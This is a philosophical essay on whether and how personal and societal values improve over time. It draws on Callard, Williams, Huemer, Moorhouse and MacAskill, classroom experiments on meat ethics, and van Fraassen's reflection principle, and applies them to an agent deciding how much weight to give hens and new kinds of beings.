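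It can seem impossible to give oneself a new value deliberately. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. If the new value follows from values a person already has, she is only working out what those values imply. For example, someone who joins a gym because she cares about her health may come to enjoy exercise, but her concern for health hasn't changed. If the new value doesn't follow from the old ones, it seems to be something that happened to her rather than something she did.

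Reflecting on one's values doesn't solve this problem. A woman committed to equality may conclude that she ought to care less about her appearance, and go on caring just as much. Callard's solution is to treat the later self as the standard. The music student tries to hear music as a real lover of music does, and she succeeds to the extent that she comes to hear it that way. Her current desires cause the change, and her later self is only the standard for judging whether it has gone well, so the future doesn't have to cause anything in the present.

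Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, objects that Callard's learners have only intellectual respect for what they pursue and no desire for it. Many people who take a music class already enjoy some music and want to hear more, so no special kind of reason is needed to explain why they enrol. But the objection has less force when someone is trying to care about something that doesn't move her. For example, the agent may believe that she ought to feel more for hens but feel almost nothing.

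Callard's account shows how an agent can rationally try to change her values, but it doesn't show that the change would be an improvement. A man who admires gangsters might work hard at becoming ruthless. He too finds himself deficient, struggles to do better, and looks up to the person he hopes to become. If he succeeds, his later self will approve. In a similar example from Carlsmith, a novel contains no falsehoods but reliably turns altruists into egoists, who are then glad they read it. Someone can judge whether she has reached her goal by her later self's standards, but she needs another reason to think the goal was good. She would also need a reason to act on her later self's values before she shares them.

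Callard notes that people who acquire values usually have help from parents, teachers or friends. The agent could spend time with people who know hens well and learn to notice what they notice. But nobody has lived with the new beings, so she has no one to teach her about them in this way.

### Tests that different views could share

People who disagree about what makes values better can often agree on signs of improvement. The clearest sign is that the change corrects a factual mistake. If the agent cares more about hens because she has learned that they feel more pain than she thought, a realist will say she has better evidence, and a subjectivist will say she understands more accurately what she cares about. Someone who thinks values are partly made can also call this an improvement, since commitments are flawed when they rest on false beliefs.

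How a person's mind changed matters too. Suppose she has 30% credence in a moral claim and then hears a speaker who convinces 90% of audiences of whatever he likes. Her credence should stay at 30%, because he was just as likely to convince her if the claim was false. If the speaker instead convinces 90% of audiences when he is right and only 30% when he is wrong, her credence should rise to about 56%. So one test of a change is whether the same process could have convinced her of the opposite just as easily. A subjectivist can't justify the test in quite this way if there is no independent truth for the speaker to be right about, but she may still not want values that anyone with enough charm could have replaced. The test has exceptions, as Carlsmith points out. People come to love whatever town they grew up in, and few of them think this discredits their love. And some arguments might corrupt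 people precisely because of their content, which the test wouldn't detect.

A third sign is that the person still understands what she used to value. Sobel traces full-information theories to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the best judge between two things is someone fully acquainted with both. If the agent came to care less about human lives while learning about hens, she should be able to explain what she used to value in human lives. If she can no longer remember why they mattered, she may have lost something rather than outgrown it. The example of the first kiss shows that nobody can pass this test perfectly, but people can usually change their minds about hens without forgetting what it was like to care about people.

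It is also reassuring if the agent would reach the same view by different routes, such as starting with the farms or starting with the philosophy, because the view then probably doesn't depend on an accident of timing. To a realist, this convergence is some evidence that the view is true, and to a subjectivist it suggests that there is a definite fact about what the agent would value.

Greater consistency is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems, because people can make their values consistent by dropping whichever of them is inconvenient. The agent would have no conflict about her fund if she stopped caring about hens. In a 1995 passage that Callard quotes, Michael Smith said that systematic reasoning can create new desires and destroy old ones, and that the result will seem more rational for the same reasons that an improved set of beliefs does. In his book *The Moral Problem*, Smith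 gave an account of how anyone can criticise what a person wants for its own sake. He rejects that account in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) and looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

These tests can't settle every case, such as that of a sadist who is well informed and perfectly consistent, remembers what it was like to be kind, and would have ended up with the same values by any route. A realist can say that the sadist's values have got worse. A subjectivist may have to accept that he is making no mistake by his own standards, though she can still oppose him. A non-cognitivist can condemn him as strongly as the realist does, but her condemnation expresses her own attitude.

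The views also differ on what the agent should do if she passes every test and still has no answer about the new beings. If there is a moral truth about them, she may not have found it yet, and more inquiry could help. If the answer is what she would think after ideal reflection, inquiry could help as long as different ways of reflecting would lead her to the same conclusion. But if there is no answer until she commits herself, she could learn everything about them and still have to decide.

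## Whether values can be expected to improve

Even if the agent could recognise an improvement in her values, she might have no reason to expect one. People who are hopeful usually point to history. Slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal everywhere, so perhaps moral views get better with time and hers will too. But many who defended slavery were as sure of their values as she is of hers, and that should worry her.

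### The record of moral error

Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that modern Western societies are probably committing some enormous wrong without knowing it. He calls a wrong a moral catastrophe if it is closer in seriousness to death or slavery than to insult, happens on a large scale, and is the fault of many people in the society. American slavery fits this description, and the blame extended to people who owned no slaves but bought what slaves produced.

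Williams begins with an induction from the past. He thinks nearly every earlier society oppressed people for their race, sex, religion or parentage, fought unnecessary wars and approved of torture. Many of those responsible sincerely believed they were doing right. The Romans called themselves civilized because they had given up human sacrifice, but they still owned slaves and crucified people. Williams's own parents grew up when racial segregation was normal, so if present values are correct, his generation is the first to find them obvious. He doubts his generation is that special, because the first generation to get everything right will probably have parents who got nearly everything right.

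Williams admits that he is not a historian and that it is largely his own impression that past wrongdoers were sincere. His use of present values to identify past wrongs is also open to objection, but there is grave moral error whether or not those values are right. If they are right about slavery and torture, such error has been normal, and if they are wrong, they contain a grave error themselves.

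Williams's other argument, which doesn't depend on history, is that a society can go badly wrong in so many ways that it may well be going wrong in one of them, even if each is unlikely. It may be mistaken about who matters. If a pig is a hundredth as conscious as a person, and the wrongness of killing is proportional to consciousness, then killing a hundred million pigs a year is a catastrophe. It may be punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, or doing far too little for the world's poor. It may also be making a mistake that nobody has thought of. Williams imagines that one half of each human brain contains a second mind that takes orders from the other half, and that nobody has noticed its frustration.

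Suppose someone is 95% confident that her society is not catastrophically wrong on each of 15 independent issues. Her confidence that it is not catastrophically wrong on any of them should be 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46%. Williams thinks the true figure is lower, because a full list would be longer and some of the errors are mutually exclusive. If all 15 were mutually exclusive, the chance of an error would be 15 × 5%, or 75%, compared with 54% if they were independent. But some errors may also occur together. Mistakes about hens, pigs and cows, for example, may all depend on whether animal suffering matters. If all 15 errors always occurred together, the chance of any error would be only 5%. The argument is therefore less precise than the arithmetic suggests, although a long and varied list still makes at least one serious mistake quite likely.

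Williams addresses his arguments to moral realists, but a subjectivist can accept something similar if she thinks people are often mistaken about what they would value with better information. Neither argument shows what the mistake is, so the agent can accept both and remain confident about her promise.

### Why error now doesn't guarantee improvement

Williams recommends treating intellectual progress as an urgent moral priority, so that societies find their mistakes sooner. This makes sense only if they can find them. A society can be sure that some of its values are mistaken and still not know whether further inquiry will improve them.

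Suppose that a society has views on 100 yes-or-no moral questions. In each generation it corrects 20% of its wrong answers and abandons 5% of its right ones. If it starts with 50 wrong answers, it corrects 10 and adds 2.5 new mistakes, so on average it ends with 42.5. If it starts with only 10 wrong answers, it corrects 2 and adds 4.5, and ends with 12.5. The second society gets worse even though it is four times as likely to correct a given mistake as to abandon a given right answer, because it has so many more right answers to lose. In general, if c is the chance of correcting a wrong answer and d is the chance of abandoning a right one, the share of wrong answers falls only if it is above

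d / (c + d)

which is 20% in this example. If views change at random, c and d are equal, and change helps only those who are wrong more than half the time.

Societies also face new questions, and an old view can do more damage as technology changes. Factory farming did not exist in 1900. A person then who gave little thought to chickens may have had much the same values as someone who buys cheap eggs today, but those values now support far more suffering.

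### The argument from convergence

Michael Huemer thinks history shows values getting closer to the truth. In *A liberal realist answer to debunking skeptics* (2016), he argues that moral views have been growing more liberal for centuries because liberal values are objectively correct. He uses "liberal" broadly, for the view that people are moral equals, that each deserves respect, and that needless violence and coercion are wrong. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. No country in 1800 was a democracy by modern standards, but about half are now. Governments in most of the world have given up judicial torture, and few people still admire conquest.

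Huemer replies to sceptics who think that genes and culture explain moral beliefs without appeal to moral facts. He says that genes change too slowly to explain why Americans turned against racial segregation within a few decades. Culture changes fast enough, but that doesn't explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. The rise of industry might explain the end of slavery, but votes for women, the decline of torture and the end of empires would then need other explanations. Huemer thinks it would be a strange coincidence if these unrelated causes all favoured one coherent outlook.

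He compares ethics with science. Ancient peoples had very different ideas of how the earth began, but astronomers everywhere now broadly agree. He thinks people can recognise some ethical truths by reasoning, but habit, emotion and upbringing get in the way. Few people can accept a view that is far from their society's, but many can accept one that is slightly different. A medieval European could more easily have concluded that execution should be reserved for terrible crimes than that nobody should be executed. Over many generations, small corrections like this could add up.

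People in any age who judge earlier views by their own will find that views have been improving, as Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Someone who takes one step in a random direction every minute would see a similar pattern when he looks back. A hundred minutes ago he was typically about 10 steps from where he is now, 25 minutes ago about 5 steps, and one minute ago one step. If he assumes that he is now in the right place, his random walk will look like steady progress towards it.

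This explains why people would see progress even if there had been none, but not why different societies ended up with similar values, because separate random walks spread apart. Something must have moved many societies in the same direction, and Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest several candidates other than moral truth. Liberal societies may have done better economically once they industrialised. Trade and the fear of war may have given countries reasons to share their neighbours' values. Or liberal influence may have spread in one great wave that could have gone differently, for example if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Each of these causes could affect slavery, voting and torture together, so these explanations don't require the coincidence Huemer objects to.

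He could answer that wealth and trade helped people to see what was right, by giving them education and acquainting them with foreigners. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite World Values Survey data showing that values shift as societies industrialise, but this fits both explanations. The explanations differ on what would happen if liberal values stopped being useful. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect advanced AI to bring this about by making human labour economically worthless. Liberal values could then weaken if people hold them because they are useful, but there is more hope that they will last if people have learned that they are correct.

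How much moral progress there has been also depends on the values used to judge it. A total utilitarian might see moral decline in smaller families, mass imprisonment and the rise in meat-eating. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that if the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, the country would now have more than a billion people, many of them leading good lives. They add that people seldom mention moral decline of this sort, because anyone who does has to defend an unpopular view.

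### What ended slavery

Abolition is the most convincing case of moral progress, but it had several causes, and they don't all support the same expectations about the future.

Argument helped the British campaign against slavery. A famous emblem of the campaign showed a man in chains with the words "Am I not a man and a brother?" Campaigners were asking the British to apply consistently the principles that most of them already accepted. Contact helped as well. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published his life story in London in 1789, and readers who had never met a slave could learn from him what slavery was like.

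Economic self-interest mostly worked against abolition where slavery was profitable. Williams says Southern slave owners in the United States were right to expect abolition to damage their economy, and wrong only to think that this could outweigh the evil of slavery. In 1833 the British Parliament set aside £20 million to compensate owners, which suggests how much some people stood to lose. Elsewhere, self-interest may have favored abolition, if slavery suited farming better than industry, but Huemer calls this explanation speculative.

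Slavery often ended because of force or political pressure. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose up in 1791, and the war that followed led to the independent state of Haiti. Abraham Lincoln went to war to preserve the United States, and freed most of its slaves partly to help his side win. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, many countries abolished slavery or the slave trade under pressure from Britain. The number of countries that did so is therefore larger than the number that independently concluded slavery was wrong.

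Pressure can change what people sincerely believe as well as how they behave. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government pressed it to stop. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. So if people still condemn slavery long after the pressure to end it has gone, that does not show that argument persuaded them.

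One test of how much of this was learning is whether the same process could as easily have led people to the opposite view. Armies and trade could have spread slavery, and often did. Equiano's account of his life could not as easily have persuaded readers that slavery was harmless. So testimony from enslaved people gave others a reason to change their minds, while a naval blockade could only give them a reason to change their conduct. Force could still help people learn indirectly, by removing the profits that had made them reluctant to accept the truth or by freeing people to speak.

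There is very good reason to think that the condemnation of slavery is an improvement, but that reason is mainly what slavery does to people, not how the change happened. The history is much weaker evidence that moral change is usually for the better. Without Britain's navy or the American Civil War, a correct argument might have taken much longer to succeed, and a powerful country with worse values could have spread those instead.

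### What a class on meat did to students

The agent is more interested in how her own values will change than in how her society's will. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020) tested a closely related question in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* They divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes at a Californian university into two groups. One group read an article arguing that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, and the other read one arguing that people should give to charity instead of buying luxuries. Each student then attended a 50-minute discussion and could watch a video on the same topic.

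Afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the others. The experimenters also obtained 13,642 food receipts for 495 of the students. Among purchases of at least $4.99, which were more likely to be meals, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that studied meat and stayed at 52% in the other. The reduction seems to have lasted at least several weeks. It came from many students buying a little less meat. Judging by the receipts, at most one student clearly became vegetarian.

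Two of the experimenters, Cokelet and Singer, had expected the students to buy less meat, but the third, Schwitzgebel, had expected no detectable change. He and Joshua Rust had found earlier that ethics professors behaved no better than other professors on measures that included charitable giving and stealing library books. Those results might reflect ethicists' settled habits or conformity to their colleagues, but they count against the idea that years of moral reflection reliably improve conduct.

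The experiment was not fully randomized, and all the teaching assistants who taught the meat classes were vegetarians. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) reports a follow-up with 730 students and both vegetarian and meat-eating assistants. This time everyone read the article about meat, and about half also watched a film with footage from factory farms. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not students saw the film. Among the 113 students with usable receipts, the share of all purchases containing meat fell from 30% to 23%, while it hardly changed among 226 students who had not taken the classes.

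Purchases fell about as much when the assistant ate meat as when the assistant did not, so students were probably not just copying their teachers' diets. But social influence clearly affected some of their behavior. The experimenters invited the students to pledge to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, and the share who pledged ranged from 5% in one discussion group to 79% in another. One assistant reported that a student had stood up and announced that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the rest.

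A change made in this way might not last. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues with 215 economics students, half of whom heard about the climate effects of meat and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Among those who heard this, meat fell from about 58% of purchases to about 54%, then returned to roughly its old level by the end of the academic year.

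### Learning or drift

The receipts alone can't establish either that the students learned something in class or that they later drifted back to their old habits. Schwitzgebel and colleagues think the class may have worked through argument, emotion or social influence, but their design could not separate these. Students had read only one side of the debate, although their discussions covered both. Nobody tested whether an equally well-taught class defending meat-eating would have moved them as far in the other direction, so it is unclear how much of the change was learning.

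In the 2020 experiment, students' opinions were also only weakly related to their purchases. The correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying it was −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. Some students may have changed their minds but kept buying meat, while others may have lost their taste for it without being persuaded. Someone who went back to eating meat might have forgotten the argument, found it too hard to act on, or thought of a good reply to it.

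The same difficulty arises when people give up a commitment to help others. Suppose a woman promises to give a tenth of her income to charity, and stops when she has children. She may have concluded, after careful thought, that she owes her children more than she used to think. Or she may have got used to a more expensive life and found a principle to excuse it. Her donation record would look the same in both cases, so even an exact count of lapsed donors would not show how many had learned something. It would help to know whether she could still explain why the giving had mattered, and whether she would have accepted her new principle from someone whose children were not involved.

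The agent can more confidently treat these results as a warning that her views may be unstable. Opinions about animals can shift by 17 percentage points after one reading and one discussion, so she should expect her view of the hens to depend partly on what she happens to read next, unless she also seeks out opposing arguments.

### Where longer reflection would lead

A single class is a poor test of what people would think if they had far more time and better help. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a future in which AI systems much cleverer than people could help everyone reflect for the equivalent of millions of years. They think it unlikely that most people with power would then come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it.

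People already agree that many things are good, such as health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone is healthy and rich, people would have to choose between theories of a good life that agree about ordinary lives but not about unusual ones. Similarly, two people who set out from the same spot in directions that differ by 5 degrees will be less than a metre apart after 10 metres but almost 9 kilometres apart after 100 kilometres. Present agreement may also be misleading because people have social reasons to hide unusual views and most have done little moral reflection.

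Better advice may not bring people's values back into agreement. People could choose AI advisers that share their starting assumptions, much as politicians choose advisers who share their outlook. They could also learn what they would conclude after ideal reflection and ignore it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a man buying his partner a birthday present. He suspects that after countless years of thought he would no longer think his partner's interests deserved special weight, but he might well buy the present anyway.

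Their main argument depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, they think the correct view would probably strike most people as strange. People might then accept it without acting on it, or, if moral beliefs always motivate, avoid learning a truth that would demand too much of them. If there are no moral facts, and each person's values are right by the standard of her own reflection, there is little reason to expect everyone's values to converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians might disagree about which of a vast range of possible experiences were best.

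According to the essay, people who never agree could still trade, with each group getting what it cares about most, although threats could ruin such bargains. MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%, partly because of the essay's arguments.

The claim that the truth would seem strange is less convincing if people approach it slowly. Huemer's medieval European would have found modern views of punishment bizarre, but nobody had to accept them all at once. In reply to a similar suggestion, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that people are rarely moved in a short time by arguments that would take them ages to appreciate. That is true of one person in one conversation, but less clearly true of a society over several centuries. Gradual change could also lead people to accept something terrible, so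 it makes strangeness less of an obstacle but doesn't show that people would move in the right direction.

More importantly for the agent, they ask whether nearly everyone would come to agree closely enough to produce one of the best possible futures, which is a very high standard. She only wants to know whether her values will be better than they are now. If she and a farmer both discover that hens feel more pain than they had thought, their values can both improve even if they still disagree about how much the pain matters. Failure to converge would be more worrying if she planned to let other people make her decisions, because their values could improve by their own standards but get worse by hers.

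Improvement may also be hard to recognise if future values look very different. A contributor to the 2026 *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who think the best futures would have recognisably human values with people who think they would have radically different ones. One group might see a change as moral growth while the other sees it as the loss of everything worth having.

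### Conditions for improvement

Values are more likely to improve when the people affected can object. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that groups who suffered discrimination and cruelty won much of their progress by protesting, striking and persuading others. These groups told others where they were wrong and made themselves harder to ignore. Such feedback also maintains the rules about promises, since a friend will complain if someone promises to help him move and doesn't come.

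Moral mistakes are also easier to correct when they are partly about facts. Williams gives the example of dolphins that die in fishing nets. A philosopher may know that it is wrong to kill self-aware beings needlessly, a scientist may know that dolphins are self-aware, and an engineer may know how to make a safer net. Dolphins benefit only once they combine this knowledge and it reaches fishers or their regulators. Williams worries that good ideas often fail to spread, since many people reject science even where experts agree.

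The agent shouldn't expect her judgements about everyday promises to improve much, because most of them are probably right already. If only 2% are wrong, change would do more good than harm only if she were more than 49 times as likely to correct any given mistake as to abandon any given right answer. If she finds in ten years that she breaks promises more easily, she should suspect that her values have drifted before she concludes that they have improved.

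She has more to gain from thinking about the hens. Her present view comes from one-sided experience, and scientists can still learn much about what hens feel. But hens can't organise or describe their lives to us, and most people benefit from cheap eggs. Improvement therefore depends on some people choosing to investigate on the hens' behalf and others being willing to listen. She can raise her own chances of improving her view by visiting farms, reading the best arguments on both sides and checking whether her conclusions suit her own interests.

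Beings of a new kind would give the agent the least feedback. Those who don't yet exist can't complain about a decision to create them or not. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could design digital minds that never complained and even enjoyed their servitude, although it might still be wrong to create them for that purpose. If the beings did show distress, the agent might not recognise it. She could still correct some mistakes, for example by learning more about which physical systems can have experiences. But on questions where she has no such evidence, she may be as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one, so her values about these beings could change many times over her life without improving on average.

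## When to defer now to values one expects to hold later

The agent expects to learn more about hens and may already have some idea how her view of them will change. If she thinks she will rightly care more about them in ten years, it seems odd to keep acting on her present view until then. But she may also expect to become less generous as she gets richer, and that doesn't seem to be a reason to be less generous today.

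### Reflection for beliefs and for values

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed the reflection principle, a rule for beliefs, in 1984 and defended it in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (1995). In its usual form, the principle is that your present credence in a claim should equal the average of the credences you might have later, each weighted by how likely you are to have it. For example, if you think you are equally likely to be 60% or 70% confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, you should be 65% confident now (Pettigrew, *Choosing for Changing Selves*, 2018).

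Van Fraassen derives this from a more general version, which also covers people whose opinions are too vague to express as a single number. The general version requires your present opinion to lie within the range of opinions you might come to hold. In his example, a weather forecaster announces one evening that the chance of rain is 50%, then updates his forecast overnight. His manual implies that the chance he announces in the morning will be below 20%, whatever data arrive. The evening forecast is then defective whether or not it rains, because it conflicts with what his methods already imply.

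The same can happen with values. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a boy called Pierino regards one block as worth three marbles, and knows that in a year he will regard one marble as worth three blocks. Today he trades three marbles for a block. Next year he buys the three marbles back for nine blocks. Each trade seems fair to him when he makes it, but he ends up with the same marbles and eight fewer blocks. Van Fraassen had come to think that arguments about sure losses were a poor foundation for the principle, because they rely on a possibly oversimplified model of how people decide. Pierino's story does show that his two valuations conflict, but not which one he should give up.

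For the agent, the corresponding rule is

present weight = p₁ × w₁ + p₂ × w₂ + …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights she might give to hen suffering after sound reflection, and p₁, p₂ and so on are how likely she thinks each of them is. A weight of 0.1 means that she treats a hen's suffering as a tenth as bad as the same amount of human suffering.

### Improvement without a known direction

If she now uses a weight of 0.1 but is sure that sound reflection will raise it to 0.3, she should use 0.3 already. She doesn't know what will persuade her, but her belief that something ought to is a reason to change now. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.05 or 0.15, the average is 0.1, so she should keep using 0.1.

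Reflection can help her in the second case even though she expects no change on average. Suppose the correct weight is either 0 or 0.2, and she uses 0.1 because she thinks these equally likely. She plans a year of study that has a 75% chance of pointing to the right answer. If it points to 0.2, her credence in 0.2 should rise from 50% to 75% and her weight to 0.15. If it points to 0, her weight should fall to 0.05. Her current weight is certain to be wrong by 0.1. After the year, she has a 75% chance of being wrong by only 0.05 and a 25% chance of being wrong by 0.15, so her average squared error falls from 0.01 to 0.0075.

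The fall of 0.0025 equals the average squared change in her weight, as it always does for someone who responds correctly to evidence. An agent who expects her values to become more accurate must therefore expect them to move. But she can't expect them to move up or down on average, because then she would already have reason to move them.

She can still think that one direction is more likely. For example, a 90% chance of rising to 0.11 and a 10% chance of falling to 0.01 also average 0.1. So she can truthfully say that she will probably come to care more about hens, even though she is right not to care more yet.

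This calculation treats values as estimates. Pettigrew calls people who think of values in this way objectivists, and gives the example of Effie, who is 20 and doesn't mind whether she joins the army. She knows that by 30 she will either greatly admire a soldier's life or think very little of it. In Pettigrew's figures, she is equally likely to value enlisting at 8.2 or at 1.8, so her present value of 5, the average of the two, is correct. An idealizing subjectivist can reason in the same way if she treats her present values as estimates of what she would value with better information. This requires a definite fact about what she would value, since otherwise she has nothing to estimate.

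### Predictable moral change

Many people expect future generations to give animals more weight than we do. If they also think those generations will have good reasons, they should give animals more weight now. Both premises are necessary, and someone may be unsure of the second. Suppose she now gives animals a weight of 0.1 and is certain she will later give them 0.3, but thinks it only 60% likely that good reasons will cause the change. If she sees no other reason to abandon 0.1, she should now use a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.22.

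Someone who adopts the values she expects to hold later can then ask whether she expects those to change too. Some people expect moral concern to go on widening for centuries. If they think each step will be justified, they should now adopt the values of the last step they can foresee, without waiting for the ones in between. Hardly anyone does this. They may be less sure than they sound that the later steps will be justified, or they may not be able to tell what those steps will be.

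An example in Briggs's *Distorted Reflection* (2009), adapted from Luc Bovens, suggests an objection. A scientist at a small-town university thinks he has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis, but he knows that most scientists in his position come to doubt their discoveries after three months, and are right to. Briggs thinks he should stand by his hypothesis until the contrary evidence arrives, because expecting evidence is different from having it. It is different, but the record of earlier disappointments is evidence he already has. If nine in ten such discoveries fail and nothing sets his apart, he doesn't seem entitled to much confidence. Similarly, if most people who study hens carefully end up giving them a weight of about 0.3, the agent has some evidence for 0.3 before she knows any of their arguments.

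Those people might have been persuaded because crowded cages hurt hens more than anyone had thought, or because intelligence turned out to matter less to moral status than they had assumed. Only the second reason would also apply to fish. If an agent knows only what she will conclude after reflection, and not why, she can use the new weight for hens but can't tell what else she should change.

### Later selves one should not follow

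The principle fails for people who expect to become worse judges. Briggs collects several examples. A drug called LSQ makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms, but someone about to take it has no reason to expect to fly. A woman eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget this dinner and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, but she should not now be only 10% confident that she is eating spaghetti. Someone about to meet a magician who could convince her of almost anything should not believe him in advance.

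An agent's values can change in all of these ways. A pill might make her indifferent to hens. She might visit a farm, be horrified, and ten years later have forgotten most of what she saw. An egg producer might hire someone with the magician's abilities to change her values.

A later self can also be worse informed without having reasoned badly. In another case that Briggs retells, monks toss a coin to decide whether to take you to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the journey with memories of a mountain journey. You go through the mountains, and the monks leave your memories alone. But when you arrive, you can't rule out that you came by sea, so you should be only 50% confident that you came through the mountains, though you were certain of it on the way.

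Van Fraassen defends the principle against examples like these. Ulysses has his men tie him to the mast because he knows that the sirens' song will make him want to steer onto the rocks. Van Fraassen argues that if something takes away a person's control over her judgement, the principle doesn't apply, because what she says afterwards no more expresses her opinion than talking in her sleep does. If she keeps control, integrity requires her to commit to changing her mind only for good reasons. Similarly, if someone in charge of a department's cookie fund is asked whether she will steal from it, she should answer by committing not to, rather than by estimating the odds. This is a good way to treat one's own future honesty, but someone deciding whether to be tied to a mast also needs to estimate the odds.

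Derek Parfit described a harder case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young Russian will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He considers his ideals essential to him and wants her to think of him as someone else if he loses them.

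Neither part of van Fraassen's defence applies to the Russian. In middle age he won't be drunk or hypnotized. He will argue for his opinions and probably say he has learned how the world works. As a young man he can resolve not to let wealth influence him, but he may have watched older men make the same resolution and break it. If he is sure he will become a conservative and follows the reflection principle without exceptions, he should become one now, which seems absurd.

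### Changes that come from good reasons

These examples suggest that one should defer in advance only to changes that one expects to come from good reasons. Briggs makes this precise for beliefs. Given some idealizing assumptions, reflection holds for anyone who is certain that the evidence she receives will be true and that she will revise her credences correctly in response. It holds approximately if she is nearly certain. *Desire's Own Reasons* similarly suggests that a person's desires have changed for the better if she has better reasons for the new ones than she had for the old. This leaves open whether such reasons come from the nature of desire or from some outside standard.

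It is hard to know beforehand which changes will meet this condition. The agent can't yet state the reasons for a change, or she could act on them today, so she has to judge the process that will change her. She is likely to think well of processes that lead to values she already favors. For example, a conservative heir who expects a year among the peasants to turn him into a socialist might sign a document to keep his estate whole. He would call the change sentimentality, just as Parfit's Russian calls his own change corruption.

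One reason to treat the two heirs differently is that the conservative would be changing his mind against his own interests, after meeting people who could tell him how they live, while the socialist would be adopting a view that lets him keep a fortune. But the socialist might also learn something as a landowner, such as that peasants who receive land without tools or credit soon lose it to moneylenders. That would be a good reason to change his plan, and his younger self would have accepted it. He might do better to ask his wife to refuse unless he can give her a reason of that kind. This would allow for new facts, though it would probably rule out any change in his basic ideals, even a good one.

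A later preference can be reasonable and still give no reason to adopt it in advance. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, rejects the principle that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at judging value, you should have it now. In her example, a fourteen-year-old girl knows that if she has a child now, she will love the child and reasonably be glad she had it. But her life will go much better if she waits, and she doesn't yet love anyone whose existence depends on her not waiting. If she waits, she will be just as glad to have a different child.

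An agent who is thinking about creating beings of a new kind should bear in mind that being glad of them later would be weak evidence that she had chosen well. If she creates them and gets to know them, she may well be glad that they exist, and reasonably so. But she might have been equally glad of other beings with much better lives.

In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh has a novel in mind that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions, but Cheragh can foresee regret either way. She can avoid this only by deciding which standards are better. If the higher standards are an improvement, she can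 defer to them now and not write the novel, but if they are just different, she has no such reason to defer.

Sometimes neither set of values is better. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Franklin, prefers health charities to educational ones and knows that by retirement he will prefer educational ones. He thinks both preferences are reasonable and doesn't expect to learn anything that favours the second. Pettigrew concludes that Franklin need not switch now. If that is right, an agent needs to defer to reasonable later values only if they rest on something the agent lacks today, such as evidence, experience or a better argument.

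### Trusting a judge

A later opinion can be good evidence even if it would be wrong simply to copy it. Pettigrew borrows an example from Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people reason separately about the same evidence. On every question, nine reach the right answer and one, whom nobody can identify, reaches the wrong one. If you are one of the ten and conclude that a claim is true, you should be 90% confident in it. If you then ask one of the others at random and she disagrees, one of you is wrong, and it is equally likely to be either. Your confidence should fall to 50%, not to the 10% she gives the claim. If she agrees, you should become certain, although she is only 90% confident herself. Pettigrew points out that the other nine could be your own future selves.

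In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) look for a general account of deference that allows for such differences. They focus mainly on modest experts, who aren't certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. Once you learn what a modest expert thinks, you know something she was unsure of, so you shouldn't always match her credences. Dorst and colleagues suggest that deferring to someone is like being willing to give her power of attorney. For any decision, you expect to do at least as well by letting her opinions settle it as by using your own.

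One of their examples can easily be adapted to the hens. The agent thinks it 50% likely that hen suffering matters a great deal. She expects that after a year of study she will be 90% confident of this if it is true, and 20% confident if it is false. Her average expected credence is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, so by the reflection principle she should already be 55% confident. But the extra 5 points arise only because she expects to end up further from the truth if the claim is false than if it is true.

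An agent should prefer to let her later self decide if her later self will know which moral claims are true and nothing is lost by the delay. Suppose that a grant to the hens would do 10 units more good than the alternative if their suffering matters a great deal, and 6 units less if it doesn't. The grant is worth making now for anyone whose credence that it matters a great deal is above 6/16, or 37.5%. An agent whose credence is 50% would therefore make it, with an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 6 = 2 units. Her later self would make it only if the claim is true, so leaving the choice to her has an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5 units. Deferring does at least as well whatever the figures are. If her later self would make the same choice whether or not the claim is true, the agent would make that choice now too. If her later self would make the grant in only one case, it will be the case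 in which the grant does more good than the alternative.

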